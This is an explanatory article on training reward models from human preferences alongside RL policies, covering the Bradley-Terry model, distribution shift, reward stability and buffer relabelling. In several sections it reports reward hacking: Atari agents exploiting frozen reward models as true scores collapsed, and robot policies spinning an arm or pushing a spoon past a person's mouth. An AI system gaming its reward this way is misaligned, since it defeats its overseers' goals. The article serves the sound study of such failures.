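# Training a reward model on everything the policy experiences, and the stability of rewards learned alongside a policy

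## How are a reward model and a policy trained at the same time?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Normally a programmer writes the rule that computes the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good rule, and agents tend to exploit any flaws. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the written rule with human judgement. A person compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and a neural network called the reward model learns from these comparisons to predict a reward for everything the agent does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this approach up to Atari games and simulated robots, and researchers later applied it to language models. The paper's method trains the reward model during the same run as the policy,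 the neural network that chooses the agent's actions.

A standard test task is the Walker, a two-legged figure in a physics simulator that must learn to walk. At each time step, the simulator outputs a state, roughly the positions and speeds of the figure's joints. The policy then chooses an action, which sets how hard each joint pushes, and the simulator computes the next state. The state, action and next state make up one transition. A segment is a run of consecutive transitions short enough to watch as a clip. Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips for their robot tasks, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. Later Walker experiments use 50 steps.

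The Walker also shows why learning a reward from human comparisons can be better than writing one by hand. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), an agent trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. An agent trained with 200 comparisons from a human trainer in place of that reward learned to walk on both legs.

### The loop, step by step

Training begins with the policy controlling the Walker while the program stores the resulting transitions. An untrained policy only flails, so a labeller has little basis for choosing between two clips. Christiano and colleagues still took a quarter of their robotics comparisons from a randomly initialised policy. PEBBLE instead rewards the agent for about the first 10,000 steps only for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that the first clips show some variety.

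Next the program chooses which pairs of segments to show. A common method is to train several reward models in parallel, usually three, and pick the pairs on which their predictions disagree most. Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidate pairs for every pair they showed. They called the rule a crude approximation and found that it made results worse on some tasks. Lee and colleagues found that it improved results for a four-legged robot but gave no extra gain on the Walker.

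The contractors who labelled pairs of Walker clips in 2017 were told to prefer the clip in which the joint where the three limbs meet moves to the right and, if the clips were about equal on that, the one in which the joint is higher. They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and they needed three to five seconds for an average pair. In most published experiments, however, a program does the labelling. It adds up the benchmark's true reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. This is fast, and it lets experimenters score the finished policy against the same true reward, but it also makes the methods look better than they are. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, uses simulated teachers with human-like faults, such as giving the wrong answer 10% of the time or attending mostly to the end of a clip. The leading methods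 did fairly well when the labels were correct but often did poorly when some were wrong.

With new labels in hand, the program refits the reward model to all the comparisons it holds. The policy then goes back to ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's predictions standing in for the missing reward. It learns to maximise the expected discounted sum

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, \hat r(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}),$$

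where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The improved policy produces new behaviour, the program cuts new segments from it, and the cycle repeats.

Systems differ in how closely they coordinate the two kinds of training. In the 2017 system, they ran asynchronously, with policy training supplying clips for reward-model training and receiving updated reward-model parameters in return. In B-Pref's Walker experiments, a labelling session takes place every 20,000 steps, and between sessions the policy trains on a fixed reward model. Both are joint learning because each network's training depends on what the other has learned so far.

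### From preferences to rewards

Labellers give no numbers, only choices, so the reward model needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. For two segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ it gives the probability that the labeller prefers the first as

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

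Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 over one Walker clip and to 1 over another. The formula then gives a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.73, that the labeller will pick the first clip. This probability depends only on the difference between the sums. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict who wins.

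Fitting the model means making such predictions agree with the recorded answers. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal L = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big( \mu(1)\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big),$$

where $\mu$ records the answer: all its weight on the preferred segment, or half on each for a tie. If the labeller did pick the first clip, the example above adds $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, to the loss. If the labeller picked the second, it adds $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31, and the correction to the network is correspondingly larger. People also slip, however obvious the choice, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random, which pulls the 0.73 down to 0.71 and keeps a single careless click from distorting the rewards too much.

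The labeller judges a whole segment, while the reward model scores one state and action at a time. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) point out in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that the model makes each estimate independently and the formula then adds them up. A single comparison therefore cannot show whether the labeller preferred a Walker segment for its push-off or its landing. Separating the two requires many comparisons between segments that share some kinds of step and differ in others.

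Comparisons between equally long segments cannot determine whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step. Adding 5 per step over 50 steps raises the two clips' sums from 2 and 1 to 252 and 251, and the predicted probability is still 0.73. The loss is also unchanged, so the data do not favour the original rewards over the shifted ones. If the second clip were one step shorter, the same shift would give 252 and 246 and a probability above 0.99, which is a good reason for B-Pref's rule of never comparing segments of different lengths. The rule has a drawback when the true reward is a constant penalty for every step taken. Any two segments of equal length would then tie, and as Metcalf and colleagues note, a simulated labeller could teach the task only with segments of unequal length.

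*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats this kind of ambiguity in general. If two reward functions produce the same preferences, preference data cannot distinguish them. The ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in use. Whether an added constant is harmless depends on how episodes end. If every episode continues regardless of what the agent does, an extra 5 per step adds the same amount to the return of every policy (500, at $\gamma = 0.99$), and the best policy remains the best. If the episode ends when the Walker falls, a large positive constant rewards the agent for merely staying upright, and a large negative one rewards it for falling over quickly. Christiano and colleagues removed all such endings from their tasks because, they said,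 the endings leak information about the goal, but the change also makes the constant harmless. They then fixed the constant by convention, shifting the predicted rewards to an average of zero.

Whether the labels carry information about the scale of the rewards depends on the labeller. Doubling the two sums from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88, so the choices of a labeller who sometimes wavers give some information about how large the differences are. A scripted labeller who always picks the larger sum gives none, because once the model ranks the clips correctly, inflating the differences always lowers the loss. Something other than the data then has to limit the size of the rewards. B-Pref passes the output through a function that keeps each reward between −1 and 1, which rules out a shift as large as 5 but allows smaller ones.

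### Three sets of data

Labels are scarce because people are slow to give them. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues estimated that the five hours of labour behind an Atari agent cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, more than the roughly $25 spent on computing. They asked for feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. In the Atari experiments, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 steps of a 50-million-step run, or 0.55%. The share can be higher in shorter runs. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained the Walker for 500,000 steps with budgets of 50 to 1,000 comparisons, so the labelled segments cover at most 1% of the run with 50 comparisons and 20% with 1,000. They collected the labels in ten sessions, one every 20,000 steps, which used up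 the budget by around step 200,000, and the policy learned without new labels for the remaining three-fifths of the run.

The reward model supplies the reward for every transition, even the labelled ones, because the labeller never assigned rewards to individual steps. The policy therefore learns entirely from the model's predictions, mostly about behaviour that nobody has judged.

The data that the policy learns from differs from the data that the labeller has judged, and it depends on the reinforcement-learning algorithm. An on-policy algorithm, such as PPO, which B-Pref uses for one of its baselines, learns only from what the current policy has just done. After each policy update, the program empties the buffer and collects new data. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from data that earlier policies produced. PEBBLE uses an off-policy algorithm called soft actor-critic, which keeps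 past transitions in a replay buffer and samples from them repeatedly, so it learns far more from each simulated step. However, old transitions carry rewards from old versions of the reward model, so PEBBLE recomputes those rewards.

| Data | What it contains | Amount in a 500,000-step Walker run with 50 comparisons | What learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled segments | Pairs of clips, each with the labeller's answer | At most 5,000 transitions | The reward model |
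| The current policy's transitions | Whatever the policy has done since its last update | A small, constantly replaced batch | An on-policy algorithm |
| All transitions so far | Everything since the start, including early exploration | 500,000 by the end | An off-policy algorithm |

The labelled segments are a small sample of the stored experience, and the sample is not random if the program picks pairs by disagreement. In the standard methods, the reward model never trains on the rest of the stored experience.

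### What changes during training

Two things change during joint learning, and the first is the data. The Walker spends most of its time on the ground early on, later lunges, and later still may stride, so the states and actions it visits at step 400,000 have little in common with those at step 20,000. How often a policy visits each state and action is called its occupancy distribution. This distribution shifts in all reinforcement learning, even when the reward is fixed and perfect.

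The reward also changes during training. The reward model might score a stored transition from the middle of a lunge at 0.3 after the fourth labelling session and at −0.1 after the fifth, although the transition itself is the same. Such a reward is non-stationary. Reward stability means how little a given transition's predicted reward changes from one update of the reward model to the next. The reward's undetermined additive constant makes stability harder to measure. If every other reward has also dropped by 0.4, the predicted preferences are unchanged and only the zero point has shifted.

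When a reward model and a policy are trained together, a new reward leads the policy to behave differently. The labeller then judges clips of the new behaviour, and those judgements change the reward again.

In 2022 Metcalf and colleagues at Apple hypothesised that a reward model will give more stable estimates, while it and the policy are both still learning, if its training exposes it to all the transitions the policy experiences and not just the few that are labelled. Their method, REED, does this by training part of the reward model to predict what happens next, a task that needs no labels. REED adds no preference data, and a footnote in the paper specifies that the reward function itself still learns only from the labelled comparisons. The hypothesis concerns the reward estimates, so a policy that walks better does not by itself confirm it.

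## Why does a reward model need to see what the policy is doing now?

As a policy improves, the labels already collected describe less and less of what it does. Experiments in 2017, 2018 and 2022 showed that training can go badly wrong when the labels no longer match the policy's current behavior. These experiments are background to Metcalf and colleagues' proposal, but they did not test it.

### How the policy moves away from its labels

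Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, write the occupancy distribution of a policy $\pi$ as the expected number of times it produces each state $s$ and action $a$ in an episode:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{h} P(s_h = s,\ a_h = a \mid \pi).$$

To get a policy's expected total reward, multiply each occupancy by the reward for that pair and add up the results. If $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one, the reward model therefore misjudges the policy as a whole by

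$$\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,\big[\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)\big].$$

The same reward model errors can be harmless for one policy and ruinous for another. Suppose the reward model overrates every step of a wild lunge by 0.5 and is right about everything else. While lunges make up 1 step in 1,000, the average predicted reward per step is too high by 0.0005. If that rises to 600 in 1,000, the average is too high by 0.3.

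Reinforcement learning also pushes the policy towards such mistakes, because it makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, including behaviour that scores highly only because the reward model overrates it. So a reward model can fit its labels well and still become less accurate, on average, on the transitions it has to score.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, points out that a reward model has to be accurate even on states the agent has never visited, because its predictions must steer the agent towards good states and away from bad ones. The agenda treats distribution shift as a worse problem for the reward model than for the policy, since further training can sometimes repair a policy if the reward model is still sound. It offers no principled solution. Imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert, had already faced a version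 of this problem. DAgger, a method from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), has the expert label the states that the learner's own policy reaches.

### A reward with two weights

Suppose the Walker's reward model has only two adjustable numbers:

$$\hat r = w_1 \cdot \text{uprightness} + w_2 \cdot \text{speed}.$$

Uprightness runs from 0 (flat on the ground) to 1 (fully upright), and speed is in metres per second. Let $U$ and $V$ be the sums of uprightness and speed over a segment. If the labeller prefers segment 1, and the model gave that choice a probability $P$, the gradients of the loss are

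$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w_1} = -(1-P)(U_1 - U_2), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w_2} = -(1-P)(V_1 - V_2).$$

Early in training the Walker struggles to get up and goes nowhere, so every clip has a speed of zero. If two such clips have $U_1 = 20$ and $U_2 = 10$, and the random initial weights are $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = -0.2$, the predicted sums differ by 1, so $P$ is 0.73 and the gradient on $w_1$ is −2.7. With a learning rate of 0.01, $w_1$ rises to 0.127. The gradient on $w_2$ is exactly zero because $V_1 - V_2$ is zero, as it is whenever the two clips have equal speeds. After many labels $w_1$ may have reached 0.5, but $w_2$ is still −0.2.

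Now the policy learns to stand. Standing still earns 0.5 per step, walking at 1 m/s earns 0.3, and running at 3 m/s earns −0.1, which is less than the Walker would get for lying motionless. If $w_2$ had started at +0.2, the same labels would have produced a model that rewards speed, and a half-upright lunge at 3 m/s would earn 0.85 per step, more than the 0.5 for standing properly. Both models fit the early labels equally well, so whether the later policy is rewarded or penalized for speed depends only on the random initial value of $w_2$.

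Many systems also apply weight decay, which pulls unused weights towards zero. The Walker's reward model would then ignore speed, which is safer but still not based on evidence about whether speed is good. A neural network has no separate weight for speed, so labels about uprightness can also change its predictions about speed, even though they provide no such evidence.

Early clips can also mislead when speed does vary. Suppose the difference in speed between any two clips is exactly twice their difference in uprightness. The labels then determine only $w_1 + 2w_2$. Weights of 0.5 and 0 predict the same preferences as weights of −0.5 and 0.5, but the second pair rewards the Walker for moving fast while staying close to the ground.

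For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their bound on the error of the fitted weights shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, but it measures error only in directions in which the compared segments differ. If every pair of Walker clips differs by 10 in $U$ and by 0 in $V$, the measured error is ten times the error in $w_1$ and does not include $w_2$, so more labels of the same kind cannot improve the estimate of $w_2$. Zhu and colleagues also construct a choice among four actions in which a policy that simply maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average compared with the best action, however many comparisons the reward is fitted to.

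Their alternative, pessimism, assigns each policy the lowest value that the data still allow and chooses the policy with the highest such value. The loss in the four-action example then does shrink with more data. With pessimism, an arbitrary positive weight on speed would not make the Walker sprint, but walking would also be discouraged until some labels covered speed. Recent theory has not removed this dependence on coverage, which also appears in the performance bounds in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026).

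Early labels may not be enough, even if they cover every kind of behaviour. If the reward model can only approximate the true reward, fitting it to one policy's behaviour gives the best approximation for that policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that language-model training may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

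### Labels from the start of training only

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. One variant gathered all its comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. A scripted labeller supplied 700 labels for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, although the appendix gives 5,000 for an Atari variant called "pretraining", which is apparently this one. The variant therefore changed the timing of the feedback but kept the amount almost the same.

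They reported learning curves averaged over five runs for the robots and three for Atari, and singled out this variant for its poor performance. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score. This produced extremely long volleys that endlessly repeated the same sequence of events.

Christiano and colleagues blamed the changing occupancy distribution. They argued that a reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward, and that maximising that part can produce bizarre behaviour. This explanation fits Pong. A beginner misses most balls, so the early clips presumably contained many lost points and very few won points. Labels on such clips would clearly show that missing is bad but give little information about scoring. An agent that returned every ball forever would then get nearly the maximum learned reward. The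 curves do not prove this account, since the experiment did not measure what reward the model assigned to particular events.

They concluded that human feedback should be interleaved with reinforcement learning. Their full method collects most labels early, so that the policy has a usable reward from the start, and continues collecting them at a falling rate as the agent reaches new states. In Atari, the rate is roughly proportional to $5/(T+5)$, with $T$ in millions of steps, so it halves by step 5 million and falls to an eleventh of its initial value by step 50 million. The Atari reward model also trains only on the latest 3,000 labels, which prevents a large number of old labels from outweighing the new ones.

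### Freezing a finished reward model

The Pong agent's reward model had no labels on skilled play. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested reward models that did have such labels. They trained agents on nine Atari games for 50 million steps, starting from recordings of an expert player. A scripted labeller compared pairs of clips by game score, with 500 pairs at the start and up to 6,300 more during training, and the program updated the reward model after every 100,000 steps. For each game, they took the reward model from the best run, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

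When Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents with a finished, frozen reward model, the agents did not do significantly better than with joint training in any of the nine games. The authors had noted that a finished model should make the task easier, because the new agent does not have to wait for it to become accurate. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse because of reward hacking, with the model's predicted reward climbing steeply while the true score collapsed. With fresh labels throughout, plus some generated automatically from the expert recordings, agents had averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye.

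One weakness that the new agents could exploit was timing. The learned reward matched the true score better when summed over 1,000 steps than over 25, and in some games an agent can profit from a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. The first agent's labels had covered its own progress from its first attempts to its best play. The new agent took a different route and found loopholes that the first had presumably never shown to the labeller. (Whether a learned reward can serve a second policy at all is a question in its own right, taken up later.)

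Hacking also occurred during joint training. Scores sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong, but the drops were temporary. Once an exploit made up a noticeable share of the agent's behaviour, it appeared in the clips and the labeller marked it down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. But the frozen runs also used a new agent, so the comparison does not show how much damage would result from only stopping the labels for the original agent.

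### Accurate predictions, bad policies

The reward models in the 2017 and 2018 results may simply have been poor for lack of data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* by giving reward models far more labels and checking them on new clips before any policy used them. They took an expert policy and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones, so its behaviour ranged from expert to random. Comparing every pair among 40, 120 or 324 of these trajectories gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 labels, all based on the true reward. A small network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units learned from these labels, and a new policy then trained on the network's predictions for a million steps, using PPO for two of the main tasks and soft actor-critic for the third, Reacher.

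In Reacher, a jointed arm must touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The table gives the results with 52,326 labels. Each pair of numbers compares the policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Score by the learned reward | Score by the true reward | Success rate |
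|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 against 3.4 | −42.7 against −5.6 | 10% against 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 against 124.0 | −27.4 against 128.9 | 60% against 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 against 10.3 | −47.2 against 248.4 | 1% against 97% |

The reward models ranked more than 90% of new pairs correctly, but they gave their highest scores to policies that mostly failed at two of the three tasks. Too little reinforcement learning cannot explain these failures, because the learned reward was higher for the bad policies than for the good ones. Training had succeeded at optimizing the learned reward, which was the wrong goal.

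The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. The true reward for this task doesn't depend on joint speed, but speed happened to rise slightly with reward in the labelled trajectories, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. This hardly affected predictions at ordinary speeds, but spinning raised the speed far beyond anything in the labelled data, and the predicted reward for speed then outweighed the penalty for missing the target. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, performance improved drastically. In the Feeding task, nearly all the labelled trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of reducing its distance from the mouth, so the policy carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

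Testing a reward model on labelled data can mislead. Tien and colleagues compared learned and true rewards using a distance called EPIC, which is zero when two rewards are equivalent for choosing policies and which depends on the transitions used to compute it. A larger network was closer to the true reward than the small one on the transitions from reward learning (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on the transitions that the policy went on to produce (0.707 against 0.598).

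More data of the same kind raised success in Feeding from 6% to 44% and then 60% across the three dataset sizes, but success never passed 10% in Reacher or about 1% in Itch Scratching. By contrast, in Half Cheetah, a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the two larger datasets produced rewards roughly in line with the true one.

### Fresh labels or exposure without labels

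These results suggest two ways to keep a reward model up to date. The labeller can keep judging new behaviour, or the reward model can train on new, unlabelled transitions. Suppose the labeller in the two-weight Walker example compares two upright clips, one walking at 1 m/s and one standing still, while $w_1$ is 0.5 and $w_2$ is −0.2. The model assigns a probability near 1 to the labeller preferring standing. If the labeller picks walking, the gradient on $w_2$ is about −50, and a single update at the earlier learning rate moves $w_2$ from −0.2 to 0.3. Unlabelled transitions alone would give a preference gradient of zero on $w_2$, even if there were a million of them covering every possible speed.

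The 2017 and 2018 experiments support using fresh labels, with some qualifications. The labels have to concern what the policy does now, and *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the usual ways of choosing clips often pick behaviour the current policy no longer shows. Fresh labels can also fail to help. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled them against each other and against the original data, and continued training both networks. Test error stayed very low, but the policies remained poor. They describe this as a preliminary exploration, and it started from a large stock of old labels, which may have outweighed the new ones. Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar transitions from the policy's reward, to keep the policy near the labelled data, made matters worse because the policy learned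 to exploit the penalty too.

None of the main comparisons tests exposure without labels, because each fresh label gives the reward model both a new clip and a judgement of it. A benefit from fresh labels therefore does not show whether the clip alone would have helped. A proper test would hold the labels fixed and vary only the unlabelled transitions. Ibarz and colleagues briefly tried a standard technique for learning from unlabelled data on their Atari observations. It hardly reduced the number of labels needed and made training less stable, and they could not tell whether the images or reward learning itself was the cause. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) later adapted the reward model to the current policy's responses during training and reported faster improvement.

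If unlabelled transitions help, they must do so by changing the features from which the reward model computes rewards. Better features could help the model generalize correctly from labels on one kind of movement to another. But a feature can be essential for predicting motion and irrelevant to the goal, as joint speed was in Reacher, and training a network to predict the next state would strongly favour keeping such a feature.

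## What does a changing reward do to the policy?

Each labelling session should improve the reward model, but it also changes the policy's goal partway through training. How much harm this does depends on what the learning algorithm carries over from before the update. An off-policy algorithm carries over old transitions, often with rewards from an earlier reward model, and a network trained on those rewards to estimate each action's long-term value. The new reward model can relabel the stored transitions in one pass, but the network needs many more updates to fit the new rewards.

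### How stored rewards become value estimates

A push that earns the Walker little now may lead to a stride that earns a lot, so the policy needs to know more than the next reward. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms therefore train another network, the critic, to estimate an action's value: the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. The critic does not have to wait for the whole future to unfold, because the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

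$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma V(s').$$

Replacing the current estimate of $Q(s,a)$ with the right-hand side is called a backup. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm in PEBBLE, approximates this. It draws a random batch of transitions from the replay buffer, computes the right-hand side for each with a delayed copy of the critic, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference. (It also adds a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random, which the examples below leave out.)

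The reward $r$ comes from the buffer. If the program saves $r$ when it collects the transition and never recomputes it, the buffer will hold predictions from different versions of the reward model. Two nearly identical lunges, one from just before a labelling session and one from just after, might have rewards of 0.3 and −0.1. The critic's inputs do not include when the reward was computed, so the critic cannot fit both rewards. The squared error is smallest at their average, weighted by how many lunges with each reward the buffer holds.

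### Stale labels and lagging values

Suppose an action always returns the agent to the same state, and the old reward model gave it a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its value satisfies $Q = 1 + 0.99Q$, so $Q = 100$. The new reward model gives the action a reward of 0, so its correct value is 0. If 80% of the stored copies of this transition still have the old reward, their average reward is 0.8. The critic then tends to the solution of $Q = 0.8 + 0.99Q$, which is 80, and further training on the same buffer won't bring it to 0.

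New experience dilutes the old labels, but slowly. If the reward changes at step 100,000, the agent takes the action at a steady rate, and the buffer keeps everything, then old labels make up 80% of that action's labels in the buffer at step 125,000 and still 20% at step 500,000. Suppose the agent could instead repeat another behaviour that earns 0.5 per step under both reward models, and is therefore worth 50. The agent should switch to it as soon as the reward changes, but a critic trained to convergence on the mixed labels would value the old action more highly until step 200,000, when the old labels fall to half.

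Relabelling sets the reward in every stored copy to 0 at once. But the critic still estimates the next state's value at 100, so the first exact backup gives $0 + 0.99 \times 100 = 99$, the second gives 98.01, and after $n$ backups the estimate is $100 \times 0.99^n$. The estimate takes 459 backups to fall below 1.

| Stored rewards | Value at the start | After 69 exact backups | After 459 | In the limit |
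|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% old, 20% new | 100 | 90 | 80.2 | 80 |
| All relabelled | 100 | just under 50 | 0.99 | 0 |

With relabelling, the estimate drops below the alternative's value of 50 after 69 backups, so the policy can make the right choice long before the estimate is accurate. Without relabelling, the estimate won't drop below 50 unless new data arrive.

A real critic is slower than this, because each gradient step moves the estimate only part of the way to its target, and the delayed copy makes the target lag. In B-Pref's Walker task, there are 20,000 simulator steps between labelling sessions. At one gradient step per simulator step, that is enough for the equivalent of 459 exact backups only if about 43 gradient steps achieve as much as one backup.

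### Why early systems used on-policy algorithms

An on-policy algorithm avoids stale labels because it discards its data after each policy update. Christiano and colleagues said they focused on policy-gradient methods because the reward changes. These methods directly raise the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. They used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the simulated robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari.

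Value estimates still lag when the data are fresh. A2C also trains a value network, and in the Atari experiments it collected five steps of behaviour per update and used that network to estimate the rewards after them. For the self-returning action, an exact backup over five rewards multiplies the error by $0.99^5$, or about 0.95, so the error takes 92 backups to fall from 100 to below 1, instead of 459.

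The policy can also get stuck if it has become almost certain of its actions under the old reward, because it will rarely try the actions that the new reward favours. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy and relies on this limit to keep it exploring. Christiano and colleagues warned that this may not be enough when the reward is changing, so they adjusted the bonus for random behaviour, the only TRPO setting they changed from its usual value. On Atari, they trained the reward model for 200 passes over its initial labels before the policy started learning, to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" from an untrained reward model. Relabelling would not help a policy that never tries the better action, because that policy produces no data on it.

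Even with these precautions, Christiano and colleagues found that training the robots on learned rewards tended to be less stable and more variable than training on the true reward, although average performance was similar. The changing reward may be one cause, but the learned reward was also wrong in places, and they did not separate the two effects.

The main drawback of on-policy learning is that it needs a lot of experience. Lee and colleagues argue that this also wastes human effort, because the labeller has to supervise a longer run.

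The 2018 Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues used off-policy learning before PEBBLE did. They were trained with a version of deep Q-learning (DQN), which learns from a replay buffer. Their buffer stored no rewards. The reward model computed each reward from the stored observation when the agent needed it, so the rewards could not become outdated. But the program sampled transitions according to a priority based on how badly the critic had predicted them, and it computed this priority only when it added or sampled a transition. After a reward update, a transition that the critic now predicted badly could still have a low priority and rarely be used for training.

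### What PEBBLE changed

Lee and colleagues observed that reusing old experience makes soft actor-critic learn efficiently but also makes it cope badly with a changing reward. PEBBLE deals with this by recomputing the reward of every transition in the buffer after each labelling session, using a reward model refitted to all the comparisons. Training then resumes, and the same reward model scores new transitions until the next session.

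The first relabelling changes the meaning of the stored rewards the most. PEBBLE's initial exploration fills the buffer with transitions that carry novelty rewards, which have nothing to do with the task. Relabelling makes these transitions usable for learning to walk. The on-policy baseline could also explore this way, but it could not keep training its policy on the exploration data.

Relabelling takes a modest amount of computation. In a run with ten labelling sessions at 20,000-step intervals, it requires roughly 1.1 million predictions in total from each reward network, and no extra simulation or labels.

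Lee and colleagues tested relabelling on Quadruped-walk, where a four-legged robot learns to walk. A scripted labeller answered 1,400 queries, and they ran each variant ten times. They started with neither relabelling nor initial exploration, then added relabelling, then exploration. The learning curves show the mean and standard deviation, across runs, of the true reward the robot earned. They describe the improvement from relabelling as significant. Adding exploration made the robot learn faster and finish at a higher level.

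The paper attributes the improvement from relabelling to greater robustness to changes in the reward model. That is plausible, but relabelling both removes contradictions and replaces older predictions with newer ones, which should be more accurate because they draw on more labels. Relabelling the whole buffer with the previous session's reward model would help separate the two effects, since the rewards would be consistent but out of date. The curves show how well the robot walks but don't measure how far the critic's estimates lagged after each update.

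With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks, including Walker and Quadruped. The on-policy baseline, a version of the 2017 method built on PPO, fell short of PPO trained on the true reward even with up to 2,100 queries. The two methods also differed in how they explored and chose queries, so the gap cannot be attributed to relabelling alone. When Lee and colleagues gave the baseline the same initial exploration as PEBBLE, its performance improved on Walker and Quadruped.

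Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) still use relabelling in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*. They trained a controller for the traffic lights at a simulated four-way junction, with a language model choosing between pairs of traffic segments. Their program collects feedback every 5,000 steps, or two and a half simulated episodes. Because of non-stationary rewards, they say, it relabels the entire buffer whenever the reward model changes. They fill the initial buffer by training the controller on an arbitrary stand-in reward, so, as in PEBBLE, the earliest data are useful for the real task only after relabelling.

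### How often the reward changes

Systems update the reward model at very different rates. The Atari system of Christiano and colleagues trained it continuously alongside the policy, typically processing one label for every ten agent steps. Ibarz and colleagues updated theirs every 100,000 steps. These experiments did not vary the update rate while holding everything else fixed, so they do not show which rate is best.

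The self-returning action shows why the answer is not obvious. Suppose the reward model is undecided about the action, so that its reward flips between 1 and 0 at each update, and the program relabels the buffer every time. The value estimate then settles into a regular swing:

| Exact backups between reward updates | Range of the value estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 47 to 53 |
| 100 | 27 to 73 |
| 500 | 1 to 99 |

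If the reward model flips back and forth between frequent updates, the critic can't adjust to each flip before the next, so it averages them out. When updates are rare, the critic adjusts almost completely to each flip, and the policy may swing back and forth too. The average is the better guide if the flips are random. But the critic's lag also delays its response to a genuine correction, and updating the reward model more often doesn't make the critic learn faster.

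A falling labelling rate should also make the reward model change more slowly over time. In the robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues made the rate proportional to $2/(T+2)$, with $T$ in millions of steps, so it halved by step 2 million. Later labels arrive more slowly, and each has less influence on the fit because it joins a larger set. The 3,000-label limit in their Atari system weakens this effect, because a new label always makes up at least 1/3,000 of the set.

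### Fixing the zero point and the scale

Shifting every reward by the same amount carries no information about the task, but the critic still has to learn new values. If every predicted reward drops by 0.4, every value drops by 40 at $\gamma = 0.99$. While the critic learns this, its estimates may fall sooner for transitions it samples often than for rare ones, which would make the rare ones look better than they are.

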